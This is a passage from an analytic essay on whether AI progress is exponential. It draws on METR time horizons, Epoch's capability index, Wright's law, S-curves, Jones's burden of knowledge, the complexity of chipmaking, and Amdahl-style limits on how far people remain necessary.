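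Part of the individual advantage may come from selection, since ambitious scientists with good funding are probably quicker to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also note that a narrower focus has benefits, because several teams working on one question can check each other's results and reach a solid answer sooner.

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, are more pessimistic. They call the gap between rising output and progress the "production-progress paradox" and warn that AI may not benefit science as a whole even if it benefits every scientist who uses it. They consider AI to have been an unhealthy shock to science so far. Medical research offers some support for this view. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*,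 describe a three-year surge in papers that analyse openly available health data, many of which report misleading or biologically implausible findings.

Progress looks stronger in mathematics. Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* cites a January 2026 *New Scientist* report that amateurs using AI had stunned professional mathematicians with their progress on long-standing problems. A month later, physicists reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in the mathematics of colliding gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Researchers had studied this mathematics for 40 years.

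A solution to an old problem is a new result, so AI can clearly do more than inflate publication counts. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians don't need to wait for experiments, and others can check their proofs line by line, whereas a false claim about diet and disease may take years of new data to expose. Solving problems that people have already posed also doesn't require anyone to open a new field, so the range of topics can narrow even as AI solves them. Hao and colleagues think that to widen what natural scientists study, AI will have to help them make new observations and run new experiments, rather than just analyse existing data.

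## Technologies that do improve exponentially, and how AI progress is measured

Several technologies with clear units of performance or cost have improved exponentially for decades. They are the best evidence against premise 1 of the doubters' argument, that progress has not been exponential, or has been exponential only because research effort grew fast.

| Technology | Start | End | Average pace |
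| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors on a leading chip | 2,300 (1971) | 80 billion (2022) | Doubled every 2 years |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | $95 million (2001) | about $500 (2022) | Halved every 14 months |
| Price of solar panels per watt | $106 (1976) | $0.38 (2019) | Halved every 5.3 years |
| Price of lithium-ion batteries per kilowatt-hour | $7,500 (1991) | $181 (2018) | Halved every 5 years |

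The sequencing costs come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The solar and battery prices come from Our World in Data, which adjusts them for inflation.

Chips have the longest and steadiest record. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He changed the period to two years in 1975, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that this pattern, known as Moore's law, held for more than 50 years. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not their speed. Until about 2005, engineers could also run smaller transistors faster without using more power. The fastest ordinary processors rose only from 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004 to about 6 billion in 2024. Designers now use extra transistors mainly to do more calculations at once, which suits AI but does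 little for a program whose steps must run in order.

Exponential progress in a few products is compatible with the roughly linear growth that Philippon found in total factor productivity. If buyers spend 1% of their income on a product, even a thousandfold fall in its price saves them less than 1% of that income. When solar panels become almost free, people still have to pay for land, installation and a connection to the grid.

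### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. If the first unit costs C, the xth costs C × x^(−b), so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The costs of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have each fallen by about 20% per doubling, which makes b about 0.32.

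Suppose a factory has made 1,000 panels, the latest one cost $100, and the cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles. The cost is then $80 at 2,000 panels, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000. If the factory makes 1,000 panels a year, it reaches those costs after 1, 3 and 7 years, so the cost falls more and more slowly. If cumulative production doubles every year, it reaches them after 1, 2 and 3 years, and the cost falls exponentially.

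In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with a constant yearly percentage fall in cost, using data on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two were hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies had grown exponentially. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since cheaper solar panels sell better, which raises production.

If Wright's law is right, steady exponential progress depends on exponentially growing production, much as progress in chips depended on growing research effort. For solar panels, some of that growth in production came from government subsidies, which paid for panels long before they could compete with coal or gas. So for these products, the record contradicts the first half of premise 1 but fits the second half, if "effort" includes production as well as research.

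### S-curves

Production can't keep doubling forever, and most technologies eventually run into physical or economic limits. Forecasters often describe this with an S-curve, or logistic curve. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the level at time t of a technology that starts near zero as A/(1 + e^(−(t−M)/W)). A is the ceiling, M is the midpoint, when growth in absolute terms is fastest, and W sets how long the rise takes.

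Well before the midpoint, an S-curve is almost the same as an exponential. In this example, both curves start out doubling every period, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Period | Exponential | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 |
| 8 | 250 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 15 | 32,000 | 970 |

After five periods the curves differ by 3%, less than the error in most measurements of technology. Someone with data up to that point couldn't tell whether the ceiling was 1,000, a million or nonexistent.

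A series of S-curves can prolong an exponential trend if each new technology takes over as the last one levels off. If the curves are added together, each also has to be larger than the last, with ceilings of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000. The pace can still be uneven, as it was in DNA sequencing. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 four years later, halving every five months, because new machines read millions of DNA fragments at once. Between 2015 and 2022, the cost took about five years to halve, so the average halving time of 14 months doesn't describe either period.

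Jin and colleagues fitted such a chain of S-curves to the number of well-known AI systems developed since the 1950s. They estimate that the current wave of AI grew fastest around 2024 and expect it to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. However, they measure the number of systems, and in a second test the number of papers, rather than what AI can do. Developers could release fewer notable systems each year even as each one improved more on the last. The conclusion also depends on no further S-curve starting, which a fit to past data can't establish.

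### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In the simplest version, the chance is h/(h + t), where t is the time the task takes a human and h is the system's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour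 tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR's own formula also lets the steepness of the curve differ between systems.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
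| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All but the last row come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons in January with more tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6. The growth is clearly exponential or faster, but the doubling time depends on the starting year and on the choice of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
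| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row has the same doubling time in both columns partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. Changing the number of tasks by about a third was enough to shorten the other two doubling times by about a fifth.

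The acceleration since 2024 may be temporary. AI companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing costs and can no longer grow faster than the total. Another post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that this kind of expansion would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

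METR can't easily check this, because the strongest models complete most of its tasks. Its test has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR has little evidence of how much further it could go. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's staff have warned people not to rely on the exact figure for Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

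In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models do worse on its tasks that require judgment. When models designed new AI tests for METR, its staff considered none of them useful.

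### A scale on which AI progress is linear

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, instead measures progress in points on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so the index can compare systems that took different tests. Each additional point multiplies a system's odds of solving a typical benchmark question by a fixed factor.

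Epoch estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The new score is above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

A constant number of points a year is linear growth, but it describes much the same progress as METR's exponential, so people may disagree about whether AI progress is linear or exponential while looking at the same models. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that about five points on the index have corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. At that rate, 15 points a year means three doublings, or one every four months.

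Neither unit is the natural one. The zero point of Epoch's index is arbitrary, so its percentage growth is meaningless. If Epoch added 1,000 to every score, a 15-point gain would fall from about 9% to just over 1%, even though no AI system had changed.

Equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

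Horizons can also grow quickly when accuracy improves only a little. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.5% it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 99.9% almost 700. This simple model ignores the ability to notice and fix mistakes. Under it, task length grows exponentially if the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace, and a system that made no errors would have an infinite horizon.

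Horizons on METR's tasks are also much longer than those on real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, an older model, was about 12 hours. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's.

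Part of the gap arises because METR compares AI with people who are new to each task. Naam notes that an expert who already knew the project might be up to ten times as fast. He also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. His 80% threshold is demanding, though, because vague instructions and faulty tools can make even short tasks fail, and his correction for this is uncertain. At longer task lengths, the success rate doubled in seven months, which is not slow.

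### Has AI progress already passed its midpoint?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data support an S-curve about as well as an exponential. It used the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting S-curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, so growth should have been slowing since then.

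An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. Models released around that date had horizons of roughly 100 minutes in METR's data at the time (94 for OpenAI's o3 and 109 for xAI's Grok 4), so the curve implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 went well past that ceiling in the month the paper came out, with even the low end of its confidence interval above five hours.

The S-curve fitted well largely because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives early models almost no weight. By that measure, its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the total squared error, while overestimating a 30-second horizon fivefold adds 4. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts about the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison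 isn't fair, because the curves were fitted to minimise different errors and some have more adjustable parameters.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives another reason to distrust the estimated ceiling. If all the data come from the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimate.

A second model by Ge and colleagues, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI system's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the step-by-step problem solving that companies began to train into models in 2024. Because the two multiply, each can prolong exponential growth while the other levels off. Three successive technologies that each made a system ten times as capable would together make it a thousand times as capable. Ge and colleagues prove that growth in such a model slows as each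 component levels off and stops once the last one has.

One forecast puts the midpoint for basic models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. It stays close to METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026, then flattens. Progress in early 2026 was probably faster than both that forecast and METR's trend. Cotra, who works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January she guessed 24 hours, but by March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

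METR's older tasks are too easy to give reliable values for the period after July, when the forecasts diverge. But its November results and the record on Epoch's index both count against a plateau by autumn 2026. Ge and colleagues call their hypothesis a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and could reply that they expected a plateau only without further breakthroughs. But unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a breakthrough, any continued growth can be attributed to a new one, and the hypothesis can't be tested.

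### How fast the inputs are growing

AI companies have achieved this progress by using rapidly growing amounts of computing power and money. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025.

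| Input or output | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of leading models | 2010 to 2024 | 4- to 5-fold |
| New AI computing capacity | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Capital spending by four companies | 2025 to 2026 | 1.8-fold |
| METR's 50% time horizon | since 2023 | 6.9-fold |
| Highest score on Epoch's index | since 2024 | 14 to 15 points |

Training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year doubles a little more than twice a year. If that pace has continued, the index has gained about 7 points per doubling, though some of that gain came from better algorithms. If each doubling adds the same number of points, steady progress requires compute to grow exponentially. If compute instead grew by the same amount each year, successive doublings would take 1, 2, 4 and then 8 years, as with the solar factory that never expands.

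Spending can't grow at its current rate for long. If the four companies kept increasing it by 77% a year, they would spend about $12.6 trillion in 2031, around a tenth of what the world economy now produces in a year. If spending growth slows before then, AI progress will probably slow too, unless efficiency improves faster.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. The weaker form of premise 1 may therefore understate AI progress, because a company with a fixed budget could still buy better AI each year. However, some of these efficiency gains come from research that also uses a lot of computing power, so they might slow if budgets stopped growing.

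Progress at Anthropic also appears to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026 and found that scores on its version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If five points on the index still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, horizons would be doubling almost twice as often, which is faster than exponential growth. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI.

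Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Training is only one use of computing power, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't settle the question.

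## Why more complex systems have taken more people

Economists have found that research productivity has fallen in many areas, but their measurements don't show why. One common explanation is that technology and science have become more complex, so each advance requires more knowledge than any one person can hold.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used this explanation against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because someone would also have to write software as capable as a human mind. They thought this required a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which would come slowly. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending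 their theories. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

Their main example was the brain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, which makes the brain's structure harder to understand. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time.

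Kurzweil answered within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints his main arguments. He argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than its wiring, because the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information and the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If the design takes up 50 million bytes, each byte must account for 2 million connections. This is possible only if the brain repeats the same patterns many times, and Kurzweil estimated that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern recognisers.

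In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) objected to an earlier version of this argument. Neurons of the same type differ in ways that matter, and the genome doesn't specify those differences. A short design can also be hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but people took centuries to work out how to play well. The size of the genome therefore limits how much information the brain's design contains, but it is a poor guide to how much research it takes to understand the brain.

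Kurzweil also repeated his argument that new methods replace exhausted ones. For example, as engineers in the 1950s neared the limit of how small they could make vacuum tubes, more research went into finding a replacement. Better tools and methods can offset rising complexity, but research productivity has fallen despite them.

Neither side's account of the brain mattered much for building AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Developers of large language models mostly took the last route. They write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts text well. Nobody chooses those numbers individually or fully understands what they do.

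This is strong evidence against the claim that capable software requires a deep theory of cognition. According to a comment on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one of Allen's examples of what AI couldn't do was infer that a tightrope walker has good balance. Language models now make such inferences easily. Kurzweil's plan fared only a little better. He expected brain research to supply methods that would speed up AI, but although artificial neural networks borrow loosely from biology, brain scans played little part in language models. He was more accurate when he remarked that much of AI had progressed without insight into how the brain does similar things.

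The complexity brake could still slow AI development in other ways. Developers who don't understand a trained model have trouble finding out why it fails, and they depend on increasingly complex chips and data centres.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) describes a more precise mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. This would be true even if nature itself didn't become harder to understand.

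In his model, everyone chooses between ordinary work and a career as an innovator. Innovators also choose a field, such as aircraft or drugs, and how much of its background knowledge to learn. Broader knowledge leads to more ideas but requires more education. A team can put an idea into practice only if its members together have all the field's background knowledge.

Suppose a field's background knowledge fits into 10 books and later grows to 40.

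| | Early generation | Later generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books of background knowledge | 10 | 40 |
| Books each innovator learns | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the field each innovator covers | one half | one fifth |
| Smallest team that covers the field | 2 | 5 |

Later innovators study more than earlier ones but know a smaller part of their field. If the amount to learn had stayed the same, the extra study would have broadened their knowledge.

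Narrower innovators have fewer ideas in this model, which slows growth. Jones's result can be rewritten in terms of β, the measure of diminishing returns in the research equation:

β = (1 − χ) + m × c

Here χ (chi) measures how much existing technology helps an innovator of a given breadth find new ideas. If χ is zero, that innovator adds the same amount each year at any level of technology. The burden of knowledge is m × c, where c is the percentage by which breadth narrows when technology improves by 1%, and m is the percentage by which an innovator's output falls when breadth narrows by 1%.

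If χ is 0 and there is no burden, β is 1. With c at 1 and m at 0.5, β rises to 1.5. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and they don't duplicate one another's work, this rise in β lowers the long-run growth of technology from 3% a year to 2%.

To test the model, Jones used US patents granted up to 1999.

| Measure | Change | Fields with the same trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventors per patent | 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 | 36 of 36 |
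| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | 29 of 36 |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | Down about 6% per decade | 34 of 36 |

The data on age are the weakest. Patents don't list birth dates, so Jones looked up inventors by name and postcode on a public website and found them for only about 7.5% of US inventors. Inventors gave postcodes only when they hadn't yet assigned the patent to an employer, so the sample isn't random. He also counted only people whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35.

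Comparing fields is a harder test of the model. The average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field, from furniture to organic chemistry, even though some fields have more to learn than others. Jones explains that people move towards fields that are easier to enter until crowding lowers expected income there to the level of other fields. Innovators then find the same amount of education worthwhile in every field, so those in fields with more to learn specialise more. Team sizes fit this explanation, averaging 2.91 inventors per patent for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices. Patents that built on a longer chain of earlier patents also had larger teams.

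Teams have probably kept growing since. *The collaborative turn and team size effects on quality*, published on the statistics site PatentWorld without a named author, reports an average of 1.7 inventors per patent in 1976 and 3.2 in 2025. Its figures and Jones's both imply growth of about 1.3% a year, which doubles team size in a little over 50 years.

Scientific teams have grown too. Jones cites research that found co-authorship had risen in virtually every field of science, engineering and social science since the 1950s. In particle physics, a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors. Over time, doctorates have also become longer, and Nobel Prize winners have been older when they finished their doctorates and when they did their prize-winning work.

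Each of these trends could have other causes. Email and cheap flights made it easier to work together, laboratories may have become more generous in naming co-authors, and young scientists may train longer while they wait for scarce jobs. But these causes don't explain why people would study longer and also know a narrower range of things, which Jones considers hard to account for unless there is more to learn.

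The burden of knowledge may explain only part of the growth in research effort. US research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, while teams have grown by about 1.3% a year since the 1970s. So most of the added researchers probably worked on additional projects rather than in larger teams. Narrower expertise could also reduce the number or importance of each person's ideas, but team size doesn't measure that.

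### Tainter's diminishing returns

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter makes a similar argument about whole societies, which he says solve problems by adding complexity, such as more specialised jobs, more layers of administration and more elaborate technology. Later additions bring less benefit than the first ones, but people have to maintain all of them. A town that floods every year gains a great deal from its first dyke and much less from its fifth, and it needs workers to repair all five. Tainter argues that ancient civilisations collapsed because the returns on added complexity had fallen so far that the societies could no longer cope with new shocks.

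Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter applied this idea to invention in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010). They used US patent records to study whether innovation will remain as productive as it has been, and concluded that the usual optimism about this may be unwarranted.

If the average patent has 2.33 inventors instead of 1.73, as in Jones's figures, patents per inventor fall by about a quarter unless each inventor contributes to more patents. But Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of research spending have risen, so larger teams alone do not show that invention has become less productive.

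Tainter's thesis also doesn't predict when returns will become too small to justify further complexity. Industrial societies have added complexity for two centuries, and income per head has kept growing. His point that complexity takes continuing work is more useful to the doubters' argument. People have to maintain and coordinate what earlier generations built as well as add to it.

### What it takes to make an advanced chip

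Chips show how far the division of labour can go. The first commercial microprocessor, which Intel released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors and needed more than one kind of expert. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their plan into a working chip. According to the account that Jones quotes, an engineer named Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

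Today no company makes a leading chip on its own. A company such as Nvidia designs it, using software from specialist companies. TSMC, which employs more than 80,000 people, manufactures it in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns on the silicon with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Each of these machines has more than 100,000 parts. About 50,000 times a second, a laser hits a droplet of molten tin and turns it into plasma, which gives off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 billionths of a metre. Mirrors then focus the light onto the silicon. ASML has more than 40,000 employees, but it buys the lasers from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies, and relies on thousands of other suppliers.

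These companies' workforces show how many kinds of expertise a single chip depends on. Producing tin plasma, designing a processor and polishing the mirrors each require different specialists. The workforces don't show how many people a single chip requires, because the companies make many products.

Even so, the number of people has grown far less than the number of transistors. Suppose a designer could lay out 2,300 transistors a year by hand. A chip with 80 billion transistors would then take about 35 million years of work. Instead, engineers write a description of what a circuit should do, and software chooses and places the transistors. Engineers also design a block once and copy it many times. A chip's design is therefore much smaller than its transistor count suggests, as Kurzweil argued for the brain.

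### How small teams build complex things

Dividing a system into modules reduces the coordination it needs. If a machine has 100 parts and any two might interfere, engineers have 4,950 pairs to check. If they group the parts into 10 modules of 10 and let the modules interact only through agreed connections, they have 45 pairs of parts to check inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 495, a tenth as many.

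Modules also hide details that most people don't need to know, which programmers call abstraction. Someone who writes a phone app doesn't have to know how a transistor works. Abstraction lets very small teams build things that once took large organisations. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp had about 450 million users and only 55 employees.

But those 55 people relied on phones, mobile networks and operating systems that vast numbers of other people had built and still maintained. Modules reduce how much each person has to know, but someone still has to know what is inside them. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in how processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. Programmers who had never needed to think about this part of a processor had to change their software to protect users' data.

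The history of chips is the doubters' best evidence. Design software has improved enormously since the 1970s, yet each doubling of chip density takes far more researchers than it did then. Tools greatly reduced the work needed for a chip of a given complexity, and companies put the work they saved into attempting more complex chips. If AI is only another such tool, it could do a growing share of the work without reducing the number of people working on the most advanced systems.

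### Whether AI would carry the same burden

More complex systems require more knowledge and coordination, but they require more people only as long as nothing else can supply these. Much of Jones's burden of knowledge comes from limits specific to people, who start from nothing, learn slowly, can't transfer what they know directly to others, and eventually retire.

An AI system also has to learn, but its developers can copy it afterwards. In the example with 40 books, the five people on each team learn 40 books between them, so 1,000 teams have to learn 40,000 books' worth of material. The next generation has to do it again. An AI system could learn all 40 books once, and its developers could then make 1,000 copies. Each copy would know the whole field, so none would need a partner just to supply missing background knowledge.

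Jones writes that new technological opportunities could make innovators productive enough to outweigh the burden, or a scientific revolution could simplify what they have to learn. He adds that faster education would help, though human physiology probably limits how fast people can absorb knowledge, a limit that doesn't apply to machines.

But an AI system without the burden of knowledge would still face other sources of diminishing returns. In the formula for β, m × c would disappear and 1 − χ would stay the same. In the earlier example, β would fall from 1.5 to 1, so steady exponential growth would still take ever more research effort. If ideas are getting harder to find mainly because people have already found the easy ones, broad knowledge helps less. Jones's model allows for both causes, but his data don't show how much each contributes.

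Coordination would not disappear either. An AI system can work with only a limited amount of information at once, so developers may still have to divide a large project among many copies. The copies would have to agree on how their parts fit together, and they might all make the same mistake. The project would therefore need managing and checking, though not necessarily by humans.

Knowledge that nobody has written down is a better reason to expect that people will remain necessary. Hoff and Mazor couldn't have learned everything Faggin knew from a book. Chip manufacturers keep many of their methods secret, and some of what their engineers know comes from years of working with particular machines. An AI system can't learn this from published papers. It would need access to the companies' records and, where no records exist, the chance to run experiments in the factory or learn from the engineers.

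## What it means for people to remain necessary

The claim that people will remain necessary can mean at least four things. For example, an engineer may be necessary because she knows something that no machine can learn, while a supervisor may be necessary only because the law puts her in charge of a machine that could run without her.

| Meaning | Example | When it stops being true |
| --- | --- | --- |
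| Machines produce nothing without people | Only a technician can start the machine | Machines can do the whole job alone |
| People do some tasks better than machines | A program designs a working circuit, and an engineer improves it | Machines do every task at least as well |
| People set the overall pace | Software designs a chip in a day, and engineers take a month to check it | Something other than human work takes longest |
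| People stay in the process by choice, to direct it and answer for it | Two pilots sit in the cockpit while the autopilot flies | Whoever is in charge decides otherwise |

People can be necessary to AI development while barely slowing it down, like a technician who has to press a button once a year. To rule out a singularity, doubters must show that people also limit the pace. People could also slow AI development by choosing to stay in charge, if each step had to wait for someone's approval. But they could reverse that choice, and their competitors may never make it.

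### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and in 2005 an online tournament let people and programs enter in any combination. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program to trust.

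Programs could already play excellent chess alone, so people weren't necessary, but people still noticed things that programs missed. That advantage disappeared as the programs improved. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled a leading program usually made the move worse. If a person disagrees with a program about ten moves in a game and is right about six, the two play better together than the program does alone, but if the person is right about only one and can't tell which, the program does better alone.

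People remain in chess by choice. Millions still play against each other, and tournaments ban computer help because players and spectators want a human contest.

Chess shows that people working with computers can beat computers alone for years and then stop adding anything. Their advantage might last much longer in chip design or AI research. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, while an engineer who changes a step in a chip factory may wait weeks to find out whether it worked.

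### How a few tasks can limit the whole

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a computation helps less and less, because the rest still takes just as long. The same arithmetic applies to any project whose steps follow one another. If the steps that take up a fraction a of the project's time become s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − a) + a/s) times faster.

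| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a project takes 100 days and machines learn to do 80 days' worth of it 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.8 days, but people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 20.8 days. The part people still do used to take a fifth of the time and now takes 96% of it. Making the machines infinitely fast would save only another 0.8 days.

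However, the people who used to do the other 80 days' work are now free to help. If five times as many people can share the remaining work, it takes 4 days instead of 20, and the whole project becomes about 21 times faster. This doesn't work for tasks that one person has to do in order, such as learning a new field before making a decision about it.

Economists use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

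Y = (a × M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, M is machine work, L is human work and a is the weight on machine work. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more machine work per unit of human work.

In the table, a is 0.8, and both inputs and output start at 1.

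| σ | Output with 100 times the machine work | With unlimited machine work | With 100 times the machine work and no people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | unlimited | 0 |
| 2 | 67 | unlimited | 64 |

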